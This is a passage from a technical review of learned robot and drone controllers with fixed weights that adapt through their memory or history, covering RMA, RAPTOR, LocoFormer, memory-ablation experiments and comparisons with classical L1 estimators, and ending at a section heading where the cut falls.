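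*SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures in 200 simulated episodes in which the friction coefficient under a four-legged robot suddenly fell below 0.1, roughly that of ice. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and this limit applies only to friction losses like those simulated. The controller also includes a safety filter, so the result is only weak evidence of how a frozen policy would perform alone.

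### Telling this failure from drift in a log

When a plant oscillates, an engineer may not know whether the policy is running in unfamiliar conditions or a parameter has drifted, but can usually find out from a good log.

| What to check | Frozen policy after distribution shift | Adaptive law that has drifted | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the trouble began | At a change in the plant, sensors or task, or soon after | After a long spell of unchanged conditions | Wear changes the plant too slowly to leave a date |
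| Whether a controller parameter moved | No | Yes, often long before the trouble | Parameters also move when an adaptive law corrects for a real change |
| Whether restoring the conditions helps | Yes, if the plant can still recover | Usually not until someone resets the parameters | A large deviation can outlast its cause |

The timing of an oscillation is not enough to identify its cause. A gain that has drifted close to instability can go unnoticed until a new command sets off an oscillation, which then looks like a reaction to the command. A moving parameter doesn't prove drift either. The adaptive controller's gain had to move after the jump in α because the old value no longer suited the plant. A gain that moves after a change and then settles is adapting as intended, but one that keeps moving when nothing else has changed is probably drifting.

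Restoring the original conditions is the most informative check, but the plant's state must be restored too. In the wind example, x reaches 2.61 after seven steps, and if the wind stops then, the policy brings x back into the trained range. If the wind stops one step later, when x is 3.46, x keeps growing. With an adaptive law, restoring the conditions can itself cause instability, as it did when Xargay and colleagues freed an aircraft's locked aileron and its control loop went unstable.

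The log should cover the whole control loop, because a frozen policy often works alongside parts that carry values from one step to the next. On the Crazyflie, the policy only sets targets for onboard PID controllers and relies on an estimator for the drone's position and speed. The PID controllers and the estimator both keep such values. To check whether the policy itself has changed, an engineer can feed the recorded observations to a copy saved on the day of installation, starting from the same internal state if it has one. If the copy's outputs match the recorded ones, the policy has not changed, and the cause of any change in behavior lies in the plant, the sensors, the task or another part of the controller.

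## Experiments that alter a controller's memory

A controller can have a memory and still not use it to adapt. Saj and colleagues' drone, for example, had a recurrent policy but sagged under added weight. Experimenters test how a fixed-weight controller uses its history by erasing its memory, scrambling it, shortening it or replacing it with a memory from another run. The results are easy to over-interpret, since a controller may need its memory for reasons unrelated to changes in the plant.

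### Using memory without adapting

Suppose a controller must hold a 1-kilogram mass at position p = 0 by pushing it, and can measure only the position. It applies the force u = −p − v, where v is the velocity. The first term pulls the mass back and the second damps its motion. The controller estimates v from the difference between its last two position readings. If an experimenter erases the earlier reading before every step, the estimate of v is always zero, the damping disappears, and the mass oscillates more and more widely. The controller therefore depends on its memory, but it would apply the same rule if the mass doubled, because nothing in its memory represents the mass.

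Omi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Under Evolving Hidden Disturbances*, found this kind of dependence in recurrent controllers for a simulated pendulum. When they hid the angular velocity, the recurrent networks learned the task but a network without memory struggled to. A longer history did not change final performance, because two successive positions are enough to recover the velocity. Longer histories did help when Omi and colleagues added random noise or a slow sine wave to the readings. The pendulum itself was the same in every run, so the extra history improved the controller's estimate of the pendulum's motion without adding information about the plant.

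A walking robot's controller may use its memory to keep track of the stride. Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, trained long short-term memory (LSTM) networks to control Cassie, a two-legged robot. When they projected one network's hidden values onto two dimensions, the values cycled through 28 distinct points, matching the clock signal the network received as input. A controller needs to track the stride whether or not the robot's mass has changed.

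Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, erased the memory of a controller for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The controller has 3,609 hidden values, labelled from a map of the fruit fly's nervous system. They tested it on seven terrains at three speeds. To succeed, the robot had to stay up for 12 seconds and cover at least 70 per cent of the commanded distance. With its memory intact, it succeeded in 19 of the 21 conditions. When the experimenters set the hidden values to zero before every control step, it succeeded in none, and every run ended after 1.14 to 1.30 seconds.

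This controller evidently cannot walk without its carried state. But Guan and colleagues never changed the robot's mass, joints or motors, so the experiment cannot show whether the memory helps the controller adapt to such changes. The reset also did more than remove information. The hidden values h follow the rule

h_{t+1} = (1 − α) h_t + α · ReLU(W h_t + B o_t + b)

o_t is the processed observation, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and α lies between 0.15 and 0.71, depending on the hidden value. Zeroing h_t removes the first term and also the connections W between hidden values, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. Even without those connections, each hidden value would normally build up to the full ReLU output over several steps if the observation stayed steady. With h_t zeroed, it reaches only α times that output. Zeroing h_t therefore weakens the network's commands whatever the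 memory contained, and a controller that used its hidden values only to smooth its output might fall over too.

The same controller has a second memory, in a branch meant for depth-camera images. Clearing it changed no action at any of 252 recorded moments, because the branch's output was zero throughout. A diagram of the network would include this memory but would not show that it had no effect.

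### What the memory contains

Siekmann and colleagues also tested whether the LSTM's hidden values contained information about the plant, by training a separate network, a decoder, to recover the robot's physical parameters from them. For the fore-and-aft position of the pelvis's centre of mass, the average error was 31 per cent if the LSTM's training had varied the physics and 62 per cent if it had not. For most other parameters, varied training gave no advantage. The decoder could make a rough guess from either kind of LSTM, because any compressed record of recent motion contains some information about the physics that produced it. Finding such information in a memory does not prove that the controller uses it.

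Behaviour is better evidence. Siekmann and colleagues trained four kinds of network, ten of each, and tested them in simulation on ten sets of physical parameters, stopping each run at 40 seconds. The table gives the average time the robot kept walking.

| Network | Fixed physics in training | Varied physics in training |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 14.8 s | 22.1 s |
| LSTM | 23.5 s | 40 s, the maximum |

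The LSTMs trained on fixed physics had as much memory as those trained on varied physics, but they averaged less than two seconds on four of the ten parameter sets. Networks without memory that were trained on varied physics did no better overall. Only the LSTMs trained on varied physics worked on every parameter set, as one would expect if varied training teaches a network to use its memory to identify the plant. The tests did not include robots whose parameters changed during a run or lay outside the training range.

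*Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning* (2025) reports a similar contrast for four-legged robots with failing joints. Training on extra joint failures made policies without memory cautious. They took smaller steps and touched the ground more often than a policy trained without those failures, even on the original tasks. Policies with memory kept about the same stride with or without the extra failures in training, and those trained on them actively compensated for the impaired joint.

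Experimenters can also transplant a memory. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on mazes and simple video games, and let them keep their hidden values whenever an episode ended and the same task restarted. In an unfamiliar maze, a network typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but only about 50 when given hidden values from a network that had already adapted. It still adapted faster when the experimenters kept only the combinations of hidden values most strongly correlated with the route and randomised the rest, but not when they randomised just those combinations.

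This is stronger evidence than a reset, because the transplanted memory supplied specific, useful information. But that information was about the route through the maze, not how the plant responds to an input. The same method could test whether a drone's memory represents its load. If it does, an unloaded drone given a loaded drone's memory should climb until the memory adjusts to the actual load.

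### More history on an unfamiliar plant

Experimenters can test adaptation directly by changing the plant and varying how much history the controller receives. They have changed real plants in robot trials like those of the drone controller RAPTOR and the legged-robot controller LocoFormer, but they can vary the history more systematically in simulation.

Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, trained transformers on two standard control problems. In the cart-pole, a controller pushes a cart back and forth to swing up a hinged pole and balance it. The acrobot is a two-link arm that must swing up and balance with a motor only at its elbow. Masses and lengths varied from plant to plant. The transformer learned to imitate expert controllers, each designed with full knowledge of its plant, but never received the plant's parameters.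 Before each test, the plant moved with no input, and a record of this motion filled the transformer's context. The transformer then took control, and each new step replaced the oldest in the context.

The transformer received the full state, including the velocities, so it didn't need a history to work out how fast the pole was moving. Any benefit from a longer context therefore more likely came from information about the plant.

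Smith and colleagues compared it with an LSTM trained on the same data and with a fixed nominal controller, the expert design for a plant with average parameters. They tested 100 cart-poles from each range and 50 acrobots.

| Test plants | Nominal controller | Transformer | Transformer compared with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, trained range | 78% | Up to 86% | Worse with 1 past step, better with 50 |
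| Cart-pole, lighter and shorter | 0% | With a long context, better than in the trained range | Worse with 1 past step, better with 50 |
| Cart-pole, heavier and longer | 20% | Declines at 50 past steps | Worse with 50 past steps |
| Acrobot, trained range | 26% | Up to 74% | No better beyond 1 past step |
| Acrobot, outside the range | Almost none | 22% with 50 past steps | Better with 50 past steps (LSTM 14%) |

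The gap between 86 and 78 per cent is weak evidence of adaptation. If the two controllers were tested on independent samples of 100 plants, the difference would have a standard error of about five points. The gap on the acrobot is much stronger evidence, but even there the nominal controller is only one fixed controller, and another might have handled more of the plants.

The transformer's own performance with a single past step is a better baseline. After 5,000 training steps, it stabilised no cart-pole from one past step, and its success generally rose as the context grew to 25 steps. After 10,000 training steps, it stabilised some plants from a single data point. One data point cannot determine three unknown parameters (the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length), so Smith and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised a default behaviour. Such a default is in effect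 a frozen policy that happens to suit many plants. The LSTM's default was stronger than the transformer's on cart-poles within and below the trained range, but the LSTM gained less from extra context. A test at only one context length could not have separated the strength of the default from the ability to use context.

The controllers in this experiment also started without information they needed. With no input, the cart-pole's motion depends on the two masses only through the ratio of the pole's mass to the total, so a 2.0-kilogram cart with a 1.2-kilogram pole moves exactly like a 2.8-kilogram cart with a 1.68-kilogram pole of the same length. Both lie within the trained range, but a given push accelerates the heavier one only 71 per cent as much. The transformer can learn this difference only from the effect of its own pushes, once it has taken control. The acrobot has the same ambiguity,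 so results from this set-up may understate what a controller could achieve if its context included some deliberate pushes.

On the heavier, longer cart-poles, extending the context to 50 steps reduced the transformer's success. Smith and colleagues suggest that the extra context can introduce misleading correlations. Training used stretches of 120 steps, so the length was not new, but the data came from plants outside the trained range. With little history, the network may use its default behavior, whereas a long record of unfamiliar motion could lead it to a confident but wrong output.

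Training without noise was much more damaging. Smith and colleagues normally added random disturbances to the expert's runs while it balanced the pole, so that the data included corrections. When they left the disturbances out, success in the trained range fell from 86 to 5 per cent with a context of 50 past steps, and was no better with shorter contexts. An expert that balances perfectly leaves almost no examples of recovering from a small error. The network's own small errors then take the pole to states for which it has no example, and a longer history does not make up for the missing examples.

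### History that leaves the input's effect misjudged

A history-conditioned controller can also fail to adapt within its trained range. In *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, the plant is a simulated population of 64 neurons that fire in response to light. Every 50 milliseconds, the controller sets the brightness to make the average firing rate follow a target. A hidden multiplier s determines how strongly the neurons respond, and training covered values from 0.6 to 1.4.

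Each learned controller used a network to predict the next firing rate at each of 101 brightness levels, then picked the level that best balanced closeness to the target against a small penalty for bright or changing light. One network received the last four firing rates and brightness levels. Another received only the latest of each, with a wider hidden layer to keep the number of weights the same. The classical controllers were a linear model with the four-step history, either fixed or updated online, and a carefully tuned PI controller (PID without the rate-of-change term). The table gives the average tracking error in hertz.

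| Sensitivity s | Network without history | Network with history | Fixed linear model | Linear model updated online | Tuned PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.11 | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.43 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| 1.2 | 1.91 | 3.01 | 3.40 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 2.52 | 4.47 | 6.06 | 1.28 | 1.54 |

History helped only at the lower sensitivities, so an experimenter who tested only those would have concluded that the network adapts. Scrambling the order of the history also raised the error by several hertz. But scrambled histories never occurred in training, so this shows only that the controller depends on the order of the history, not that it estimates s.

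To control the neurons well, the network must account for how much a small increase in light raises the firing rate, and this sensitivity should increase with s. The network with history used a value for it that rose only 39 per cent as steeply as a simple online estimate. When the researcher supplied that estimate as an extra input, the figure rose to 84 per cent and the error at s = 1.4 fell by 3.2 hertz. The estimator updates after every step, so it uses a much longer record than the four steps the network receives. The experiment therefore does not show whether four steps contain too little information about s or whether training failed to teach the network to extract it.

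Misjudging the effect of light does not fully explain the errors. A version of the network that stopped training much earlier adjusted its expected response even less, at 9 per cent, but its error at s = 1.4 was only 2.6 hertz. Longer training improved the network's predictions of firing rates but worsened its control of them, so researchers can't rely on prediction accuracy instead of testing the whole loop.

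The tuned PI controller, which has fixed gains and remembers only a running total of its error, beat the history-based network at every sensitivity of 0.7 or higher. Feedback on the error can correct for many changes in a plant without identifying them. The online-updated linear model had the lowest error in every row of the table, but each run lasted only nine seconds, with a new target every 1.5 seconds. These conditions are ideal for updating because they provide plenty of excitation and leave no time for slow drift. The differences between the predictive controllers nearly disappeared when the noise inside the neurons was quadrupled.

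### Running for longer than the training did

A recurrent network doesn't discard old data after a fixed time, so during a long run its hidden state can reach values that never occurred in training.

Suppose that one hidden value obeys h_{t+1} = 0.999h_t + x_t and that the signal x_t stays at 1. Each training run starts from h = 0 and lasts 300 steps, by which time h has reached 259. In use, h passes 950 after 3,000 steps and levels off at 1,000. For most of the run, the rest of the network receives a value almost four times as large as any it received in training, so training gives no assurance that its output is correct.

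Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, call this account the unexplored-states hypothesis. They studied recurrent language models, which predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. Some models trained on passages of 2,048 tokens became much worse at prediction beyond that length. According to the hypothesis, a model fails on long sequences when training has exposed it to only some of the internal states that long sequences produce, and it has trained long enough to specialise in those states.

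Three observations support the hypothesis. Models trained on longer passages handled long texts better. One model developed the fault only after extended training, as one would expect from gradual specialisation. In a small Mamba-2 model, the spread of the hidden values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

The best evidence comes from changing the state in which training sequences begin. Normally every sequence starts with the hidden values at zero. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu briefly continued the training of existing models with four other kinds of starting state:

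- Random noise of a fixed size helped the smallest of the three models a little and did not help the larger two.
- Noise matched to the average and spread of real final states helped the two smaller models but not the largest.
- The final state from an unrelated passage repaired all three.
- The final state from the preceding part of the same long text worked about as well.

The repair worked better when the starting states were closer to those that long sequences produce. A starting state from an unrelated passage was good enough, so training required realistic starting states but not long texts. Five hundred extra training steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, extended reliable prediction from roughly 2,000 tokens to 128,000.

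### Why this is not parameter drift

The toy value h and the drifting gain k of the one-state plant both accumulate past signals, and both can cause trouble long after the start. But with a delay of 0.1, a gain above 15.1 makes the loop unstable regardless of the controller's training. A hidden value of 1,000 is harmless in itself, and a network trained on values that large can process it correctly. In the repaired language models, the hidden values were larger than before at almost every position. The repair worked because their distribution no longer changed much beyond the training length.

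The two faults also differ in their timing. The gain k keeps rising as long as a disturbance persists, so a controller that passes a test of any length could still fail later. The hidden value h nearly reaches its final level within a few thousand steps, so a somewhat longer test would expose the fault under that signal. This depends on the memory fading. With a factor of exactly 1, it would not fade, and no finite set of starting states could cover the range of h.

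The main evidence about unexplored states comes from tests on text, so it is not known how often these states cause problems for controllers. In those tests, a bad prediction did not change the next word the model received, whereas a controller's mistakes change its next measurement. A controller might therefore fail faster than a language model, although good feedback could return the plant to familiar conditions.

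The nearest results from controllers are encouraging. Siekmann and colleagues' training runs lasted at most 300 steps, or nine seconds, but the LSTMs trained on varied physics walked for the full 40 seconds of every simulated test. Li and colleagues ran pairs of trials that differed by a tiny disturbance and measured how the gap between them changed over 1,000 steps. The gap grew in untrained networks but usually shrank in trained ones. The trained networks' hidden values settled into a repeating loop and returned to it after a disturbance. Li and colleagues attribute the loop partly to the restarting of episodes, which disturbs the memory at regular intervals.

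A robot's stride might have a similar effect, but a cooling system that holds one temperature for weeks has no strides or episodes. Its network would receive a nearly constant signal for far longer than in most training runs. Li and colleagues have not tested tasks without that periodic structure. A designer could use the fix from language models and start some training runs with hidden values saved at the end of others. If the saved values came from a different plant, the controller would also get practice at discarding an outdated memory.

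A controller's performance can decline over a long run even if it has no memory. *Invariant Control Strategies for Active Flow Control using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes controllers for the flow of a fluid past an obstacle, trained in simulations that stopped at time 20. They performed best between times 10 and 20, then settled at a worse level when the simulation continued. One of them was a plain feedforward network, which has no recurrent state. The paper suggests that the training runs were too short to include the later consequences of the controllers' actions.

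Engineers can separate these causes with a comparison that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu devised for text. They gave a model a whole passage, then only its most recent part, and measured how much the prediction changed. The faulty models depended heavily on tokens from the distant past. To test a controller, an engineer would replay the whole log through one copy of the network and only the last few minutes through a second copy whose memory starts at zero, then compare their actions. If the actions agree, old memories are not causing the poor performance. If they differ, the engineer can let the short-memory copy control a simulated plant, starting from the same plant state, and see whether it does better.

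## Robot trials of history-conditioned controllers

Experimenters usually test a controller on a real robot by adding mass, swapping a propeller or locking a joint, then watching whether the controller recovers with its learned weights fixed. They seldom erase or transplant its memory. Trials on real robots include effects that simulators leave out, such as delayed sensor readings and bending frames, but most are short and many are single demonstrations.

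The approach became prominent in 2018 and 2019, when researchers at OpenAI trained recurrent networks in simulation to turn a block, and later the faces of a Rubik's cube, with a five-fingered robot hand. They varied the simulated physics widely and kept the weights fixed when the networks controlled the real hand. When they erased a network's memory partway through a simulated run, the next moves took longer, but later moves became faster as the memory refilled. In 2021, Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik proposed Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method for legged robots that trains the memory separately from the policy.

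### The two stages of RMA

In RMA's first stage, the simulator gives the policy the true conditions, such as mass and motor strength, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to use them. In the second stage, another network learns to infer those conditions from recent motion, because no simulator supplies them on a real robot.

Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation*, applied this scheme to drones. Their simulator describes each drone and its disturbances by a list e of 34 numbers. An encoder μ compresses the list to eight numbers, z, and the policy π turns z and the current state x into motor speeds:

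z = μ(e), motor speeds = π(x, z)

The first stage trains μ and π together. In the second stage, a network φ receives the last 100 states and actions and outputs an estimate:

ẑ = φ(last 100 states and actions)

The true z is available in simulation, so training only has to reduce the squared difference between z and ẑ. On the real drone, φ replaces μ and all the weights stay fixed. For the one-state plant, the first stage would learn u = −(a + 1)x with the true a supplied, and the second would learn to compute the estimate â.

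Zhang and colleagues tested the controller on two real drones, weighing 267 and 985 grams, whose motor constants differ by a factor of more than 100. A PID controller turned the desired path into commands for thrust and turning rate, and the policy turned those into motor speeds. For comparison, they replaced the policy with a fixed controller tuned on each drone using its measured parameters. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in centimetres over three flights per test.

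| Test | Small drone, fixed | Small drone, adaptive | Large drone, fixed | Large drone, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Wind up to 3.5 m/s | 17.5 | 13.0 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Off-centre weight | 26.0 | 13.0 | 40.4 | 16.7 |
| One motor at 80% thrust | 47.0 | 32.5 | Failed | 57.2 |

With nothing disturbing the drone, the controller that had the correct parameters did slightly better than the adaptive one. When the drone carried an off-centre weight, the adaptive controller's error was at most half that of the fixed one. Training had included changes like the weight and the weakened motor, but not wind that varies over time. In that wind, the adaptive controller did better only on the small drone.

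The large drone adapted quickly, going from standing on the ground to its commanded climbing speed in about 0.2 seconds, the time 100 steps take at 500 steps a second. When Zhang and colleagues added the weight in flight, several of the eight numbers in ẑ jumped and stayed at new values. A lasting shift in ẑ together with better tracking is stronger evidence of adaptation than either alone.

But a shift in ẑ does not identify what changed. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, point out that a heavy drone can move just like a lighter one with weaker motors. They trained a decoder that turns a single ẑ into a range of possible drones. They also note that when the two stages are trained separately, μ may encode facts that no history of motion reveals, so φ can never fully match it. Their version trains all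 three networks together.

### RAPTOR: a thousand teachers and one student

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) set out to train one controller for almost any quadrotor. They first tried training a single recurrent network with reinforcement learning, but saw no sign that it would converge. They then split the problem into many easy ones.

They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with realistic combinations of mass, size, motor delay and thrust curve, and used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher for each one. A teacher flies only its own drone, so it needs no memory, and the simulator also gives it the true motor speeds and any outside force. Each teacher took 31 minutes to train on one processor core, and all 1,000 learned to fly well.

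The student is a recurrent network with 16 hidden values and 2,084 parameters, small enough for the processors on tiny drones. In each round of training, the student flies all 1,000 simulated drones. At every step, the teacher for that drone computes the motor commands it would have given, and gradient descent moves the student's commands towards them. The student doesn't receive the drone's parameters, and different drones need different commands in the same situation, so it can match the teachers closely only by inferring from its history which kind of drone it is flying.

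The teachers flew the first ten of 1,000 rounds, and the student flew the rest. The data therefore included the student's own mistakes and the right corrections. Smith and colleagues trained transformers on undisturbed expert runs, which contained neither.

Eschmann and colleagues flew the student on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Water bottles made up half the weight of the heaviest, which only hovered with that load. On a figure of eight, the average error was 11 centimetres at 10 seconds per lap and 20 centimetres at 5.5 seconds per lap. Using one general policy for different quadrotors seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. On the Crazyflie, the general policy had an error of 19 centimetres on the faster figure of eight, compared with 17 centimetres for a policy trained for that drone alone.

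Height is the best test of whether the student adapts or has one fixed response that happens to suit all ten drones. One drone can produce about 1.75 times its own weight in thrust and another about 3.9 times, so they need roughly 57 and 26 per cent of their maximum thrust to hover. A policy whose commands depended only on position and motion would give both drones the same command at the target height, and at least one would settle too high or too low. In the real flights, most of the error was horizontal. A drone also kept its height when the experimenters rested a tool on top of it in flight, unlike the drone in Saj and colleagues' tests, which sagged.

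The student could have done this without estimating the drone's weight. Its inputs include its previous motor commands, so it could have learned integral action, adding a little thrust at every step while the drone is too low. A linear formula applied to its hidden values predicts the thrust-to-weight ratio, accounting for 95 per cent of the variation between simulated drones (R² = 0.95). As with Siekmann and colleagues' decoder, this shows that the hidden values contain the information but doesn't prove that the controller uses it. Either mechanism would be adaptation with fixed network weights, but they would fail differently, because integral action corrects only steady errors.

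### RAPTOR outside its training conditions

Several tests went beyond anything in the student's training.

| Test | Corresponding condition in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on in mid-air at 4.5 m/s | Starting speeds up to 1 m/s | The drone recovered |
| Flights of 50 seconds | Sequences of 5 seconds | No visible decline from lap to lap |
| One, two or three propellers replaced with a different type | Four identical propellers | Stable flight along a path |
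| A frame that bends | Rigid frames | Stable flight along a path |
| A simulated drone with thrust 12 times its weight | At most 5 times | Stable, but with a large height error |

For the first test, a pilot accelerated the drone by hand, then pressed a button that handed control to the student with its hidden values reset to zero. The student had to stop the drone before it hit anything, starting with no information about it. This addresses the concern that a controller might crash while still gathering data, but the test was a filmed demonstration and does not give a success rate.

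The long flights bear on the problem of unexplored states that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found in language models. The student flew for ten times its training length without trouble, and on many occasions until the battery ran out after several minutes. Its design may help. It is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates each hidden value by the rule

h_{t+1} = (1 − g) h_t + g n

where g lies between 0 and 1 and n between −1 and 1. The new value is a weighted average of the old one and n, so if h starts at zero it can never leave the range from −1 to 1. A stored value in an LSTM has no such tight limit. The bound rules out unlimited growth in the hidden values but does not ensure that the network responds correctly to every combination of them.

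The last row of the table resembles the one-state example in which the estimate â could not rise above 2. If the student's memory cannot represent a drone that strong, the student will keep commanding too much thrust, and only the resulting height error can reduce the command. When Eschmann and colleagues limited the simulated drone's thrust to five times its weight, the drone tracked its path very well.

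In real flights, some of the drones also bobbed slowly up and down, a fault that had not appeared in training. These drones took their velocity directly from a motion-capture system, over a link that delayed the readings. Delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation reproduced the bobbing. The student runs 100 times a second, so the delay lasts one to three steps, enough to pair each motor command with the wrong response. Eschmann and colleagues think the student relies too heavily on changes in velocity to infer the drone's properties. This is plausible but unproven, since delay can also make a controller without memory oscillate. Unmodelled dynamics also made the classical adaptive laws fail, but the bobbing here did not require any parameter to drift.

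### LocoFormer: remembering a fall

RAPTOR and RMA handle changes that become apparent within a fraction of a second. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) addressed changes so large that the robot may fall before it has enough data to adapt. They trained one transformer in simulation to make about 100,000 randomly generated robots walk or roll. The robots had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and the transformer receives no description of the robot's body.

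The main innovation is that the controller keeps its memory after a fall. In ordinary training, a fall ends the episode and clears the memory. Here an episode contains several attempts with the same robot, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the total reward over all of them. A fall still reduces the total reward, but the loss can be worthwhile if the attempt provides information that the controller uses in later attempts.

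Attending to the whole history at every step would take too much computation, so the transformer divides it into segments. In Liu and colleagues' example, a segment is 128 steps and the network has six layers. Each layer combines the current segment with stored values from the previous segment. Those values already contain information from the segment before that, so each layer extends the reach by one segment. The maximum memory is six earlier segments plus the current one, which is 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second.

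Liu and colleagues tested the transformer in simulation on models of ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. They ran each robot in 1,000 environments with rough ground and scored, from 0 to 1, how far it moved towards a random goal. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, was the hardest for most of the controllers.

| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON1 |
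|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, scored from the start | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network (GRU), same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer given the robot's geometry, with a 64-step memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Transformer trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Five seconds of practice raised the average by only 0.02, so on most of these robots LocoFormer needed either very little history or no adaptation. TRON1 is better evidence for long memory, because practice helped most on that robot and the controller with a short memory nearly always failed there despite having the exact geometry. In a separate test with twice the training range of physical variation, robots of all four types stayed up longer when they had more time to practise.

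The recurrent network's low score, 0.37 against 0.96, may have more to do with how hard such networks are to train directly by reinforcement learning than with what they can remember. LocoFormer's GRU was trained that way, an approach Eschmann and colleagues had abandoned because their network didn't converge. RAPTOR's student, a GRU with only 16 hidden values, learned by imitating teachers and flew ten real drones, so recurrent networks can adapt across robots. Walking robots are also more varied and harder to control than quadrotors, and nobody in either project tried the teacher method on them.

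### LocoFormer on damaged robots

Liu and colleagues then put the same network on real robots made by Unitree and altered them, in some cases while they moved.

- When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs, and was walking again after two or three seconds. The training set contained no three-legged robots.
- They ran a robot on two legs with no ankle motors and a single point of contact per foot. It fell on the first attempt. With the memory of that fall kept, it walked stably on the third.
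- They removed the robot's lower legs. It first stepped in place, then began to swing its thighs further and moved forwards. The main text gives the delay as seven or eight seconds, but a caption gives it as tens of seconds.
- They disabled the wheels of a rolling robot, and it changed to walking. When they restored the wheels, it went back to rolling.

After seven seconds, a memory of at most 18 seconds could still hold everything the robot had tried since the start, but perhaps not after tens of seconds, when a chance movement might have played a larger part.

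The wheel test is the most informative about drift because it shows what happens after the fault is gone. The rolling robot returned to its original gait, whereas Xargay and colleagues' adaptive law went unstable after they freed the jammed aileron. A controller with limited memory should recover as the rolling robot did, provided that the robot's new gait still produces evidence that the fault is gone. A robot that stopped using its wheels entirely would produce no evidence that they worked again.

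These are demonstrations, and one success is weak evidence of reliability. Even if it was the only attempt, the true failure rate could be as high as 95 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, who produced all of the results, also work at Skild AI, a company that develops such models. Another laboratory could provide much stronger evidence by choosing the faults to test in advance and counting every attempt.

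Academic groups have succeeded with the same general approach on other legged robots. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave a controller for the two-legged robot Cassie both a short and a long history of its measurements and inputs. With weights trained only in simulation, Cassie ran 400 metres in 2 minutes 34 seconds. This supports the use of long histories on real robots but doesn't test LocoFormer's more surprising claims about missing limbs and learning from falls.

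### Learned encoders and L1 estimators on the same drone

An engineer can write the estimator by hand if the aim is only to cancel an unknown force. Two groups have compared a classical L1 estimator with a learned encoder on a Crazyflie. In both studies, the L1 estimator supplied a three-number estimate of the force to a neural policy with fixed weights. The encoder, trained as in RMA, takes the last 50 states and actions as input.

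The first comparison is from the DATT project of Huang and colleagues. The second is from *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas, 2026), which tested both versions of DATT against its own method. The table gives tracking errors on the real drone in centimetres. The two groups used different paths and error measures, so errors can be compared only within a row.

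| Test | Group | L1 estimator | Learned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth path, hanging plate | Huang and colleagues | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Smooth path, plate and wind | Huang and colleagues | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Zigzag path, plate | Huang and colleagues | 12.2 | 16.4 |
| Zigzag path, plate and wind | Huang and colleagues | 16.1 | 19.3 |
| Flying close above a box, then clear of it | Zhou and colleagues | 7.1 | 8.6 |
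| Varying wind | Zhou and colleagues | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Hanging weight, 20% of the drone's mass | Zhou and colleagues | 7.4 | 7.2 |

The L1 estimator did better than the encoder in five of seven tests, and the encoder won the other two by less than a centimetre. In Huang and colleagues' tests with the plate but no wind, the encoder was no better than giving the policy an estimate of zero. The evidence is weak because the spread within each of their tests, roughly 4 to 8 centimetres, is larger than the gaps of 2 to 4 centimetres between the methods.

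Simulation poorly predicted how the methods would compare on real drones. Huang and colleagues' encoder was slightly ahead of the L1 estimator in simulation, with an error of 5.5 centimetres against 6.2, but fell behind it on the real drone. They think the encoder did worse there because real histories differ from simulated ones, whereas the L1 estimator keeps correcting its estimate against the measured velocity. In Zhou and colleagues' simulator, the L1 estimator was clearly ahead in all four tests, but on the real drone the two methods were close.

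The L1 estimator depends on a model of the drone, and its advantage disappears when that model is badly wrong. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, drones varied up to ninefold in mass and far more in motor strength, but every L1 controller assumed the same mid-range drone. The better of two L1 designs stayed within 2 metres of the path in 77 per cent of 100 runs, while the RMA-style controller did so in every run. The classical estimator is at least as good, and much easier to analyse, when an unknown force acts on a familiar drone, but a learned memory is more useful when the drone is unknown.

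Zhou and colleagues' method had a lower error than either estimator in all three hardware tests. It keeps the policy's weights fixed and models the disturbance with a formula that has 75 coefficients and a scale parameter. It adjusts all of these by gradient descent at every step. Unlike the encoder's window, the coefficients retain the effect of old data. Zhou and colleagues confined them to fixed ranges and used a smaller step size on the real drone than in simulation, to avoid aggressive reactions to noise. They did not observe bursting but warn that it could occur and suggest adding excitation to prevent it.

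### Flights of minutes

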